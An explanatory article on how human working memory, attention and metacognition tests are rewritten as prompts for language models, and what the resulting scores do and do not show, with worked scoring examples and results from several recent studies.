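# Human cognitive tests used as prompts for language models, and what their labels do and do not show

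## The human tests and how they earned their names

Psychologists have devised many laboratory tests of human memory, attention and self-monitoring. Researchers have recently been rewriting these tests as prompts for large language models, which are computer programs that have learned from large amounts of writing to predict how a text continues. They score the model's replies much as a psychologist would score a person's, and they usually keep the human name for the result. A model that recalls lists well gets a "working memory" score. Researchers may credit a model with "metacognition", or thinking about one's own thinking, if its stated confidence tracks its accuracy. Most of these tests are behavioural probes, which means that researchers score only the replies and don't examine the model's internal workings.

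A psychologist who learns that someone has a high working memory score expects that person to follow difficult prose and reason well about unfamiliar problems, because decades of research on people support those expectations. Whether the names of these tests justify similar expectations of a language model depends on what the human tests involve and what evidence supports their names.

### Holding information and working on it

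Someone who hears a phone number and repeats it a moment later is using short-term memory. Saying the number backwards is harder because the person has to rearrange the digits while remembering them. This takes what psychologists call working memory, the limited capacity to hold information briefly while using or changing it. *About the Distinction between Working Memory and Short-Term Memory* (Aben, Stapert and Blokland, 2012) distinguishes short-term memory, which maintains information, from working memory, which also manipulates it.

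The limits are tight. According to the review *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, material that a person does not rehearse lasts about 15 to 20 seconds. George Miller's well-known estimate of how much fits was seven chunks, give or take two, and Nelson Cowan later revised it to four, give or take one. (A chunk is whatever the person treats as a single item, such as a familiar word or a date.)

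The term "working memory" owes much of its fame to a model that Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch published in 1974, in which a "central executive" directs attention and coordinates two stores, one for speech and sound and one for images. Many psychologists still use this model, though they disagree about its parts. They also use the terms "working memory" and "short-term memory" loosely. Aben and colleagues found authors who treated the two as synonyms, and statistical studies in which the two were barely distinguishable. In one of those studies, 403 people took 12 different memory tests. A single common factor explained 37% of the variation in scores, and the working memory tests were only slightly more closely tied to it (an average loading of .65) than the short-term memory tests (.56).

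### Running the tests with people

Digit span is the simplest of the tests. *Effects of Parkinson's disease and dopamine on digit span measures* describes a procedure in which an experimenter reads out digits at one per second and the participant repeats them in the same order (forwards span), in reverse (backwards span) or in ascending numerical order (sequence span). Lists start at two digits and grow by one, with two lists at most lengths. *How do we measure attention?* describes a computer version in which each digit stays on the screen for one second and the participant types the list. That test ends when the participant misses both lists of the same length, and the score is the longest length with at least one correct list. Forwards span is a standard test of short-term memory, and the other two orders also require some manipulation of the digits.

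A complex span task alternates the items for recall with a second task, such as checking sums, which gets in the way of simply rehearsing the list. The most familiar example is operation span. According to the HED Task Catalog's *Operation Span Task* entry, the participant works through a set of three to seven pairs, each consisting of a sum to verify and a letter or word to remember, and then recalls the items in order. A set of three might go like this:

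| On the screen | What the participant does |
|---|---|
| Is (4 × 2) − 1 = 7? | Answers "yes", correctly |
| F | Tries to remember it |
| Is (9 ÷ 3) + 4 = 8? | Answers "no", correctly (it is 7) |
| K | Tries to remember it |
| Is (5 × 2) − 6 = 4? | Answers "yes", correctly |
| R | Tries to remember it |
| Recall the letters in order | Types F, K, T |

Two of the three letters are in the right position, so the participant earns 2 out of 3, or 0.67, for this set under partial-credit scoring and zero under all-or-nothing scoring. If the participant had typed all three letters but in the order F, R, K, only the F would have counted, because the score depends on position.

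The sums are scored separately, mainly to check that participants are doing them. A participant who ignores the sums and silently repeats the letters turns a complex span task into a simple one. In *The cognitive load effect in working memory*, Langerock, Oberauer and colleagues therefore excluded people who got less than 80% of the second task right. The timing can also be strict. In their experiment, each letter appeared for three quarters of a second, followed by a quarter-second blank and six seconds of tones, which the participant had to classify as high or low. With six letters in a series, the participant had to remember the first letter for about 41 seconds and make either 18 or 36 decisions about tones before the signal to recall.

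In an n-back task, the participant watches a series of items and says whether each one matches the item shown n positions earlier. In a 2-back task with the letters B, K, B, M, K, M, the third and sixth letters are matches because the same letter appeared two positions before each. The fifth letter, K, has also appeared before, but three positions back, so the right response is "no match". The participant has to keep the last two letters in mind and replace the older one at every step.

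*Normative data on the n-back task for children and young adolescents* points out that the n-back, unlike the span tasks, has no separate processing task and never requires the participant to recall a list. The review *Exploring the n-back task* raises the possibility that people sometimes rely on a sense of familiarity instead of active recall. Both kinds of task are called working memory tasks, although people's scores on them correlate only weakly.

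### What "validated" means

Working memory capacity is a construct, an attribute that nobody can observe directly and that researchers infer from behaviour on tests. Psychologists validate a test by gathering evidence that its scores measure the construct in its name. Construct validity is how well the evidence supports interpreting the scores that way.

A test first has to be reliable, which means it should rank people in roughly the same order across sittings or across halves of the test. The standard complex span tasks mostly score between about .7 and .9 on the usual scale, where 1 is perfect consistency. Burgoyne, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Working Memory Capacity and Attention Control*, attribute this largely to design, because psychologists built these tasks to tell people apart and score them without using response times. Tests of attention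 have generally been less reliable. Friedman and Miyake (2004) gave nine of them to 220 undergraduates and found an average reliability below .60.

A reliable test gives consistent scores, but it may not measure the ability it is named for. Researchers also look for convergent evidence (agreement between measures that should agree) and discriminant evidence (a weaker relation between measures that should differ). Scores should also predict the abilities that the theory ties to the construct.

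Psychologists developed complex span tests because simple span scores rarely predicted how well adults understood what they read. As Burgoyne and colleagues recount, psychologists in the 1970s had expected short-term memory to matter for reading, since a reader has to remember "the doctor" to make sense of a later "he". Daneman and Carpenter argued in 1980 that comprehension takes storage and processing together, and they built a test that demanded both. Participants read sentences aloud, judged whether each made sense, and then recalled the final word of every sentence. Scores on this reading span test predicted verbal SAT scores and two other measures of reading comprehension, while digit span and word span did not predict comprehension. A 1996 meta-analysis of 77 studies confirmed that complex span predicts comprehension better than simple storage tests do. The advantage also appeared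 in children with learning disabilities. Their working memory scores explained 5% to 27% of the variation in reading measures beyond what short-term memory explained, while short-term memory scores explained 1% to 7% beyond what working memory explained.

The best-known figures for reasoning come from a 1999 study by Randall Engle and colleagues. They gave people several tests of working memory capacity and several of short-term memory, then used a statistical model to estimate what the tests of each kind had in common, which removes much of the noise specific to any single test. Working memory capacity and short-term memory correlated at .68, meaning they shared about 46% of their variation. Working memory capacity still predicted fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems) when short-term memory was held constant, with a coefficient of .59. The coefficient for short-term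 memory was −.13 when working memory capacity was held constant, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Burgoyne and colleagues, including Engle, take this to mean that what matters is control of attention. Some of their evidence comes from tasks with almost nothing to remember. In one, 203 people had to look away from a flashing cue, and those with higher working memory capacity made fewer errors. In a 2021 study of more than 400 people, working memory capacity no longer significantly predicted fluid intelligence once the researchers accounted for attention control.

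Other psychologists interpret the evidence differently. Aben and colleagues cite a review that found correlations with intellectual ability of .48 for working memory and .35 for short-term memory, and they doubt that so small a difference means much. They also describe a re-analysis of several key data sets, in which the storage common to simple and complex span accounted for most of the tests' predictive power. Both sides accept that complex span scores predict reasoning but disagree about why.

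The dispute extends to what happens inside a single trial. People recall less when the second task keeps them busier, and researchers express how busy as a ratio:

cognitive load = aN / T

Here a is how long each operation occupies attention, N is the number of operations and T is the time available. If each tone occupies attention for half a second, three tones in six seconds give a load of 0.25 and six tones give 0.5. On one theory, memories decay while attention is elsewhere, and people refresh them in the gaps. On a rival theory, the distracting material enters memory and interferes with the list, and people use the gaps to clear it out. Both theories predict that load also hurts recall when all the distraction comes after the whole list. Langerock and colleagues tested this in three experiments, mostly failed to find the effect, and concluded that neither theory can explain the results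 in its current form.

So a test can earn its name before anyone has settled how people do it. We should therefore distinguish three things that "working memory" might mean beside a score. It may be an operational label, which stands only for performance on a specified task under specified conditions, though philosophers have long argued over whether a concept can amount to no more than that. It may refer to the construct, in which case readers can fairly ask for the kind of evidence just described. Or it may come with a mechanistic claim about which internal parts and processes produce the behaviour, such as the claim that people refresh decaying memories.

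Evidence about what a test measures in one group may also not apply to another. Burgoyne and colleagues warn that the same "working memory" task may reflect different abilities in children and in young adults. Even among adults, a test can be too easy for the best performers. In one analysis, the top third's scores on the standard operation span task did not correlate significantly with fluid intelligence until the researchers added longer lists. Burgoyne and colleagues also advise against equating any single task with an ability, and recommend using at least three tasks for each construct.

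### Monitoring and control

Monitoring is judging one's own performance, and control is changing what one does in response to that judgement. For example, a quiz contestant who answers "Canberra" usually has some sense of whether the answer is right (monitoring) and may withdraw it if the doubt is strong enough (control).

The standard account of how monitoring and control fit together comes from Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*. They divide cognition into an object level, which does the task (such as searching memory for a capital city), and a meta level, which tracks and adjusts the object level. In monitoring, information flows up from the object level to the meta level, and in control it flows back down and can start, continue or stop an action. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening to a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. The meta level contains a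 model of the object level, but not vice versa.

Monitoring and control could each exist without the other. A system with only monitoring would have information about what was happening but no way to change it, and a system with only control could act but would get no information about the results. Evidence of one is therefore not evidence of the other, and psychologists measure them separately. They typically measure monitoring by asking the person for a judgement, and control by recording something the person does, such as how long they study an item.

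The judgements come in several kinds. Before studying, people can say which items will be easy to learn. Later, they can predict whether they will still remember an item they can recall now, and they can say whether they know an answer they cannot recall (the "feeling of knowing"). After answering, they can say how confident they are. Nelson and Narens report that the first three kinds do not correlate highly, so someone who is good at one may be mediocre at another.

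People's monitoring partly guides their control. In one experiment, students spent longer on the items they had expected to find harder. In another, the experimenters told students to study each item until they were sure they would get everything right on the test. The students stopped when they felt ready, but recalled 49% of the items.

Results like that explain why Nelson and Narens refuse to take self-reports at face value. They treat introspection as behaviour to check against an outside fact, such as whether the person later gets the answer right, much as someone who studies telescopes looks for where the instrument distorts. The same check works on a language model that writes "I am 90% sure". In *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, Oh and Gobet (2025) go further and translate the two-level scheme into algorithms for language models, but they have not tested this proposal.

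### What a language model receives and returns

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one, often the most probable, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Researchers who have access to these probabilities can use them as a second measure of confidence. A model may write that it is 90% sure of an answer to which it assigned a probability of only 0.6, so anyone testing its monitoring has to specify which measure they are using.

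A model's visible context is the earlier text of a prompt or conversation that it can still read when it answers. This makes the model's task very different from the human tests. In the experiment by Langerock and colleagues, each letter left the screen after three quarters of a second, but a letter in a prompt ordinarily stays there, even if the model is told otherwise. In *WMIP*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a test in which models keep track of changing totals. They tell the model that it cannot refer back to the starting values, but note that the full sequence remains in context.

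Models can also produce written steps, intermediate reasoning that comes before the final answer (researchers often call this chain of thought). The steps join the visible context, so they serve the model rather as a notepad serves a person. Their effect can be put in terms of probabilities. Oh and Gobet describe a training method that measures the usefulness of written steps as

log P(correct answer | question and steps) − log P(correct answer | question)

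where P is the probability that the model assigns. If the steps raise the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the difference is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39.

How much a model can write depends on the response protocol, which is the set of instructions, output limit and scoring rule researchers use to collect replies. Hou and colleagues gave models the same items under a 16-token limit, which leaves room for little more than a number, and under a 512-token limit. They point out that researchers cannot tell from a final answer whether the model maintained the running total as it went along or recomputed it from the text still available to it, so even the 16-token limit leaves this question open.

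## How a human task becomes a prompt

To give a 2-back test to a language model, a researcher has to decide what to tell the model, how to show it the letters, what form its answers should take and how much it may write. The researcher also needs software to find the answer in each reply and a rule for what counts as correct. Psychologists make similar decisions when they test people, but some parts of the human procedure, such as showing a letter for half a second or having the person press a key, have no equivalent in text.

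Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) list such changes in *CogBattery*. They adapted 13 laboratory tests as text and gave them to 54 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models come from 23 families (series such as Llama or Qwen) and have between 0.36 billion and 141 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The tests cover working memory, control of attention, memory for lists and stories, reasoning about other people's beliefs, and metacognition. No single group of people has taken all 13 tests, so the researchers compare the models with human data from each test's source study, mostly records of individual participants. The table groups most of the tests by their main change.

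| Main change | Tests | Other differences from the human version |
|---|---|---|
| Materials or earlier trials stay visible | Digit span, n-back, operation span, word-list learning, source memory (who said what in a story), wagering on one's answers | No timing on the span tests or n-back; no practice on the n-back; no real delays before recalling the word list; no real sweets to wager |
| Time pressure and movement disappear | Stroop, flanker (respond to the middle symbol in a row), go/no-go (respond to one colour, hold back for another) | Written labels replace colours; typed words replace key presses; no reaction times |
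| The written items stay the same | Stories about false beliefs, questions about what one person thinks another thinks, quiz questions with confidence ratings | Models see the quiz questions with the answers in both orders |

Hou and colleagues did not test people on their text versions, so a gap between a model's score and a person's could come from the rewriting as well as from the model.

### Instructions and practice

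Experimenters usually show people how a test works and let them practise, so anyone who is confused can ask questions. Hu and Lewis (2024) point out in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* that models are less likely than people to express uncertainty. Before each n-back sequence, they therefore gave the model a complete example of 24 letters with the correct answers. In another version, they imitated a practice session: the model worked through four-letter sequences with feedback and started the real test only after two correct answers in a row. Qwen 1.5 14B Chat failed to do this in ten attempts. It had probably not understood the task, so its low n-back score is poor evidence about its memory.

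Instructions can also reveal too much. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person matches cards by colour, shape or number and has to work out the current rule from feedback. The rule changes without warning, and the human instructions deliberately omit the possible rules. For *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2026), de Langis, Park and colleagues wrote one prompt based on the human instructions, a second that added a strategy, and a third that also organised everything under headings. Llama 3.1 70B got 31% right with the first prompt, 50% with the second and 40% with the third, while Qwen2-72B got 32%, 48% and 52%. Healthy adults get about 77%. Even the first prompt helped the models somewhat, because its sample answers named colour, count and shape, the rules that people have to discover.

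### Items that stay on the page

A researcher can give a model all the letters of an n-back test in one message, or send one letter per turn and wait for an answer each time. Hu and Lewis sent one per turn, and they object that an earlier study changed the demands on working memory by presenting all the letters at once. Sending one letter per turn makes the procedure look more like the human one, but the earlier letters are still in the model's input. The model keeps no record of its own between turns, so the software resends the earlier letters and answers each time.

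Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, defend giving the model a visible history. They argue that the model still has to manipulate information, even though it no longer has to maintain it. They also tested how much a visible history helps people, using eleven participants. In one task, participants searched boxes for hidden tokens while trying not to reopen boxes they had already ruled out. They averaged 0.90 from memory and 0.98 when they could see their earlier moves. On card sorting, the history raised their average from 0.78 to 0.84. These are rough figures from a small group, but they suggest that a model with a visible history is most fairly compared with people who have one too.

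CogBattery's word-list test shows how a visible list can change what a score means. In the human version, participants try to learn 16 words over five rounds. They recalled 7.20 words on average in the first round and gained about one and a half words per round after that. The models recalled 13.50 words in the first round, then lost about 0.3 words per round. The rise in people's scores measures learning. A model can copy the words from the prompt in the first round, so its scores are not evidence of good memory at the start or poor learning afterward.

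Even with the list visible, the models made mistakes when they had to say which words had been on it. They wrongly accepted 28% of the words that had not been on the list, compared with 4% for people.

Researchers can remove the test material from the prompt before the model answers. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) first described the human test conditions in the prompt and asked models to answer as a participant would. This did not change how human-like the models' digit span scores were. They then built a two-stage system in which the model reads the material and writes notes in a store with four slots, and the software calls the model again with only the notes and the question. This brought scores on the working memory tests much closer to human scores. However, the four slots copy Cowan's estimate of human capacity, so some of the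 resemblance is by design. The system also often cut off the end of a list of digits, a mistake people rarely make.

### Speed and ink

Many tests of attention measure how fast people respond. In the flanker task, people respond to the middle letter in a row within about half a second. They are usually right even when the neighbouring letters call for a different response, so the key measure is how much the conflict slows them down. De Langis and colleagues could not measure reaction times in models, so they used accuracy and the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. Their flanker scores therefore measure something different from the standard human scores.

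In the human version of the Stroop test, the word "red" might appear in blue ink, and the participant has to say "blue". Most adults read so automatically that the word interferes with naming the colour. CogBattery replaces the ink with a written colour label, and the model has to name the label and ignore the word. The models' accuracy fell from .926 when word and label agreed to .555 when they conflicted. People's accuracy on the original test fell only from .976 to .925. On conflicting trials, models answered with the word itself 38% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

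Models may make errors on the text version because they confuse the word with the colour, rather than because they cannot suppress a habit. In the human test, reading competes with the less practised skill of naming a colour. In the text version, the word and the colour are both text, so either problem would produce the same error. The result also depends on the size of the model. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the average drop in accuracy exceeded the human drop by only .043, with a 95% interval that included zero.

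Models can also fail Stroop tests when the words are coloured. Suketu Patel and colleagues gave models such a test, and Neuroscience News reports that GPT-4o scored 91% on very short lists but 15% on lists of 40 words. People stay accurate even on long lists, according to EurekAlert!, a science news service. The written label therefore cannot fully explain models' trouble with Stroop tests. GPT-4o's high score on short lists suggests that it could follow the instruction, but that something about longer lists made it stop.

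### From reply to score

A researcher has to tell the model what form its answer should take, and this can change the task. Hu and Lewis asked for sentences such as "K and M are different", which name the current letter and the one n positions back. Unlike an answer of "no match", this format shows which earlier letter the model picked out. It also makes the model write down an intermediate result, which a person pressing a key doesn't have to do.

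Haznitrama and colleagues gave models the same abstract pattern puzzles in two formats. GPT-5 got 54.0% right when it chose from eight options and 60.5% when it composed its own answer. Claude Sonnet 4 got 56.0% and 38.5%, so which of the two models scored higher depended on the format.

Researchers also limit how much a model can write, whereas human tests more often limit time. A person running out of time can still guess, but a model that reaches its limit while still reasoning may never give an answer. Haznitrama and colleagues turned off reasoning for two models on the puzzles because they were reaching the limit and doing worse.

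Software called a parser then extracts the answer from the reply, and the researcher has to decide what to do when it finds none. CogBattery counts such replies as wrong. This hardly affected its results, because most of its tests restricted the form of the reply and the parser failed on only 238 of more than 366,000 records. Haznitrama and colleagues leave unreadable replies out of their score for the box-searching task, which is

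score = (tokens found / tokens required) × (1 − avoidable errors / valid guesses)

A model that finds 6 of 8 tokens and makes 4 avoidable errors in 40 valid guesses scores 0.75 × 0.9, or 0.675. Another 20 unreadable replies would not change the score. Excluding them makes sense if the score is meant to measure only memory, but it overstates the performance of a model that often fails to answer.

Free-form answers are harder to score, and some researchers have another language model grade them. Ivanova (2023), in *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology*, warns that this may be circular, because questions that are hard for the model taking the test may also be hard for the model grading it. She recommends using a different class of model as the grader and checking its grades against human grades.

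### Difficulty from the wrong source

Developmental psychologists have long known that a child can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. For example, infants of six to nine months look towards objects that an adult names, so a test that required them to speak would miss what they understand. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) applies this idea to models. An auxiliary task demand is a feature of a test that makes it harder for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Turning the sums in an arithmetic test into a story adds an auxiliary demand, but using larger numbers does not, because it makes the arithmetic itself harder.

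Hu and Frank tested 13 models in pairs of formats that target the same ability. In one pair, the model either had to write the answer or only had to assign the correct answer a higher probability than the alternatives. In another, the researchers either asked the model which word was most likely to come next or read the word's probability directly. For the tests scored as right or wrong, they measured the difference in log odds:

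demand gap = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

Here p₁ is accuracy in the less demanding format and p₂ is accuracy in the more demanding one. Suppose a small model scores 90% and 60%, and a large one scores 95% and 90%. The gap is about 1.79 for the small model and 0.75 for the large one. Hu and Frank found that larger models had significantly smaller gaps on analogies, word prediction and judgements of grammar. They did not find a significant effect of size for trick questions with a tempting wrong answer.

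A small model's failure is therefore weaker evidence of a missing ability than a large model's failure on the same test. But it is not always obvious which format is less demanding. Hu and Frank compared the probabilities of the possible answers, while Haznitrama and colleagues put eight options in the prompt. The wrong options can distract a model, which may be why GPT-5 did better when the prompt left the options out. Hu and Frank acknowledge that their notion of a demand is informal and that nobody yet knows what the human difficulties correspond to inside a model.

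The wording of a prompt can matter too. De Langis and colleagues wrote 30 prompts for each task by paraphrasing the instructions and varying the layout. For card sorting, some versions differed only in details such as whether a colon or a dash followed the word "Item". Accuracy varied little across versions on easy tasks but considerably on card sorting and the flanker task. An average over 30 prompts is more trustworthy than a score from one, although the researchers caution that their prompts may not cover the full range of possible responses.

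### Items the model has read before

Psychologists publish their tests, and language models train on published text. Ivanova separates two questions researchers should ask: whether a model has trained on the task, and whether it has trained on the particular items. Using a new list of random digits addresses the second question but not the first, since the model may have trained on many descriptions of the digit span test.

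Her main example is the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of fewer than 300 hand-written puzzles that researchers introduced in 2012 as a test of everyday knowledge. In one, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too small, and the reader has to say what "it" refers to. By 2020, models got more than 90% of the puzzles right. But researchers found that simple word associations were enough to solve over 10% of them. In one study, models still beat chance when the researchers deleted the part of the sentence needed to work out the answer. The puzzles are now freely available online, so a high score shows little about a model's general abilities.

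Writing new items helps avoid ones the model has already seen, but Ivanova warns that items from crowd workers or computer programs can be poor, and that items written by a model may suit that model. Changing one word in a famous puzzle is not enough to make it new. Hou and colleagues used published materials for several CogBattery tests and did not check whether their models had seen them. Familiarity matters less in Hu and Frank's experiments because the experiments compare two formats on the same items. Hu and Frank see no strong reason why having seen the items would help more in one format than in the other.

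### Whether to let the model write its working

Researchers disagree about whether models should write intermediate steps during these tests. Many of the human tests leave little room for deliberate strategies. In the flanker task, for example, a person responds in half a second, which is too fast to reason about the answer. A model that writes several hundred words before naming the middle letter is doing something very different.

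That is a good reason to ask for direct answers, as CogBattery does for 51 of its 54 models. Momentè, Suglia and colleagues (2025) also ask for direct answers in *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests*. Their reason is that different ways of eliciting reasoning may improve different abilities by different amounts, and they wanted an approach that did not depend on any of them.

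Other researchers let models reason in writing because models are often built to work that way. Haznitrama and colleagues mostly kept each model's default reasoning, and de Langis and colleagues suggest that written steps might perform some functions of the "central executive" in Baddeley and Hitch's theory of working memory. People also talk to themselves silently during memory tests, so a ban on written steps may take away an aid that human participants have.

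The effect of having a model write out its reasoning varies by task. When de Langis and colleagues turned on reasoning in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, its accuracy on conflicting flanker trials rose from .638 to .985. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to reason scored .910, compared with .471 for the ordinary version, although the extra training may explain part of that difference. The reasoning version did no better at card sorting. Haznitrama and colleagues found that turning reasoning off improved scores on multiple-choice text puzzles.

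Ivanova advises testing people and models under similar conditions by default and justifying any differences. It is not clear what "similar" would mean for written steps. Suppose a model doing operation span writes "letters so far: F, K" after each sum. It is rehearsing the letters, which the sums are there to prevent. But forbidding the note would not put the model in a person's position, because F and K are still in the prompt and the model doesn't have to remember them. In a test like this, a ban on written steps mostly limits how much the model can work out before it answers. Researchers who want to know what a model can do without written reasoning should ask for direct answers, and those who want to know how well it performs in ordinary use should allow the steps. To test whether it can retain a list, they have to remove the list from the prompt.

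## Span and n-back tests of working memory

Language models can repeat much longer lists of digits than people can, but many struggle to repeat a short list backwards. De Langis and colleagues asked six open-weight models from 2024 to repeat lists of 50 digits and to reverse lists of 15. Adults typically manage about seven digits forwards and five backwards. The researchers also gave the models two complex span tasks, operation span and reading span. The table shows the models' average accuracy beside rough estimates for people.

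| Model | 50 digits forwards | 15 digits backwards | Operation span | Reading span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | .99 | .21 | .93 | .97 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.00 | .59 | .92 | .98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.00 | .18 | .99 | .92 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.00 | .83 | .99 | .94 |
| Qwen2 7B | 1.00 | .00 | .96 | .66 |
| Qwen2 72B | 1.00 | .51 | .93 | .97 |
| People (rough) | .00 | .00 | .53 | .48 |

De Langis and colleagues conclude that models have a larger working memory capacity than people, but add that the advantage shrinks when a task requires more than repetition. Their conclusion would follow if the models had taken the tests under the same conditions as people.

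### Repeating and reversing digits

A span test estimates capacity by finding the point at which people fail because they cannot hold any more items in memory. People have to remember the digits, but a model only has to copy them from the prompt. A person who could look at a list of 50 digits would also get nearly all of it right, but that would not show a digit span of 50. De Langis and colleagues found no upper limit on the models' forward span. Longer lists might eventually have reached the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once, but developers already publish that figure.

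Hou and colleagues say that their digit span results are not estimates of capacity, because the digits stay visible. In CogBattery, the models repeated 75.0% of nine-digit lists correctly, compared with 32.7% for people. When the task was to repeat only three digits backward, the models got 61.1% of lists right and people got 96.1%. The human figure for nine digits may be too high, because the human version adjusted the length of the list to the participant, so the people who saw nine digits had probably done well on shorter lists.

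A model that can copy 50 digits should find nine easy, but CogBattery includes models with fewer than a billion parameters, while the smallest model in the study by de Langis and colleagues had 7 billion. Size also matters for reversal, since the larger model in each of the three families in the table reversed digits much better than the smaller one. Four of the nine CogBattery models with at least 27 billion parameters lost no more accuracy than people did when reversing a list.

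*Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs*, a 2026 study of 15 frontier models, found that the contrast persists, with near-perfect forward recall and a sharp drop in backward recall.

The digits are still in the prompt, so the models must be failing to use them correctly, not losing them. Models may have had little training in reversing sequences, because text often repeats a passage in its original order and rarely in reverse. The study of frontier models instead proposes interference. Some limits on human working memory seem to arise because items interfere with one another while a person manipulates them, and this could also happen in a system that stores everything perfectly. The scores fit either explanation.

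The same study found that models with better backward spans also did better on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard test of reasoning with abstract patterns, and on ARC-AGI-1, a collection of grid puzzles for AI systems. The study therefore proposes backward span as a benchmark for the "working" part of working memory. This kind of evidence is relevant because complex span tests came to be accepted as measures of working memory partly by predicting how well people reason. But more capable models tend to do better on many tests, so a correlation across 15 models does not show that reversal and reasoning depend on anything more specific than general capability.

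De Langis and colleagues tested whether written reasoning improves span scores, using two Qwen3 models from 2025, with reasoning turned on and off, and a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to reason. Reasoning helped the weaker models on backward span but did not improve reading span. The weaker models still fell short of a perfect backward span score, even though writing out steps should make reversal easy, since a model could number the digits and then list them from last to first. Most of the errors came from reasoning that never reached an answer or that included invented material, so some of these failures reflect difficulty completing a written response, which has little to do with memory.

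### Operation span

Whether models beat people on operation span depends on the study. The six models that de Langis and colleagues tested scored between .92 and .99, while people scored roughly .53. In CogBattery, the models averaged .582 and people .763.

Much of the disagreement seems to come from which models took the test. Hou and colleagues repeated the comparison with only the 33 models that got at least half the letters right on the shortest, three-letter lists. Those models scored .066 above people (95% interval −.007 to .115), which is not a reliable difference. Choosing models by their scores and then comparing those same scores would inflate the result, but the difference was nearly the same (.057 to .070) when the researchers chose and compared models on separate trials. Only two of the nine largest models scored below the human average.

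The low overall average therefore reflects models that could not do the task even with three letters in view. The scores do not show how large any model's working memory is, because the test never required the models to remember the letters. A high score does show that a model can pick the right items out of a mixed sequence and report them in order, which is useful in its own right.

### An apparent limit of three

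The best-known claim that a language model has a memory limit like a person's comes from the n-back task. *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (Gong, Wan and Wang, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, on 1-back, 2-back and 3-back. At each level, the model received 50 sequences of 24 letters, one letter at a time, and had to answer "m" for a match and a dash otherwise.

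Eight of the 24 letters in each sequence were matches, so a model that always answered "no match" would be right 67% of the time. To avoid rewarding this, Gong and colleagues relied on a measure called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). It compares the hit rate, which is how often the participant reports a match when there is one, with the false alarm rate, which is how often the participant reports a match when there is none:

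d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of about 0. A hit rate of 69% with a false alarm rate of 31% gives about 1, and rates of 90% and 10% give about 2.6.

Gong and colleagues defined a model's capacity as the value of n at which its d′ falls to about 1. For GPT-3.5, this happened at 3-back, even when they told the model after each letter whether its last answer had been right, or asked it to explain its answers. Adding random symbols to the letters lowered performance further. People's performance also drops markedly at 3-back, so they described the model's limit as strikingly similar to the human one. They suggested that the limit might come from the model's architecture and that its mechanisms might resemble those of human working memory in some respects.

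The estimate of three is less reliable than it looks, because 3-back was the highest level tested and the estimate depends on a threshold chosen to suit the task's difficulty. GPT-4 did far better than the other models, but the study did not test it beyond 3-back because of the cost. The version with explanations was also a weak test of whether written steps help. The prompt asked for the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning for each letter could not affect the answer for that letter.

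### Doing a different task

Hu and Lewis suspected that GPT-3.5 had trouble understanding or sticking to the n-back task. They gave Gong and colleagues' sequences to eight models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-3.5 Turbo. In each answer, the model had to name the letter n positions back, and the main score was the proportion of answers that named the right letter. The models fell into three tiers.

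| Tier | Models | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Qwen 1.5 14B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 1.5 32B | 1.00 | .09 to .15 | .08 to .22 |
| Middle | Gemma 2 27B, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.00 | .57, .51 | .36, .43 |
| High | Qwen 2 72B, Llama 3.1 70B | 1.00 | .81, .99 | .84, .93 |

In a 2-back task, the model compares each letter with the one two positions earlier, so the right answer for the last letter in B, K, M, K is that K and K are identical. A model that answers "K and M are different" has compared the last letter with the one just before it, which would be correct in a 1-back task. Qwen 1.5 14B, the weakest of the eight models, did this almost without exception throughout its 2-back sequences.

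Hu and Lewis also gave models 2-back instructions and measured the probability each model assigned to the answers that would be correct for 1-back, 2-back and 3-back. Qwen 1.5 14B assigned the highest probability to the 1-back answers, even when the prompt included a complete worked example of 2-back. Gemma 2 27B did the same when given only the instructions, but adding the example made the 2-back answers most probable. Llama 3.1 70B assigned the highest probability to the 2-back answers from the instructions alone.

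Gemma 2 27B seems to have understood the task at the start, but it did not keep doing it. Early in a 2-back sequence, it mostly named the letter two positions back. About halfway through, it began to name the letter one position back more often. In 3-back, it shifted to 2-back answers even sooner. Its average 2-back score of .57 includes both the fairly good early answers and the poor later ones.

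The model's own mistakes probably contributed to this drift, because each answer becomes part of the text that the model reads before giving the next one. Hu and Lewis tested this by filling in the answers for the first part of the sequence themselves. The more 1-back answers they put in, the more often Gemma 2 27B gave 1-back answers afterwards. Putting in correct 2-back answers did not increase its later 2-back answers to the same degree.

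Llama 3.1 70B did so well that Hu and Lewis raised n as far as 10. They tested it with the standard prompt and with one that included worked examples of every level from 1-back up to the one being tested.

| Llama 3.1 70B | 8-back | 9-back | 10-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the right letter, standard prompt | 75.25% | 66.08% | 57.1% |
| Judged the match correctly, standard prompt | 83.33% | 78.25% | 71.92% |
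| Named the right letter, graded practice | 79.83% | 80.17% | 71.67% |
| Judged the match correctly, graded practice | 90.08% | 90.08% | 84.75% |

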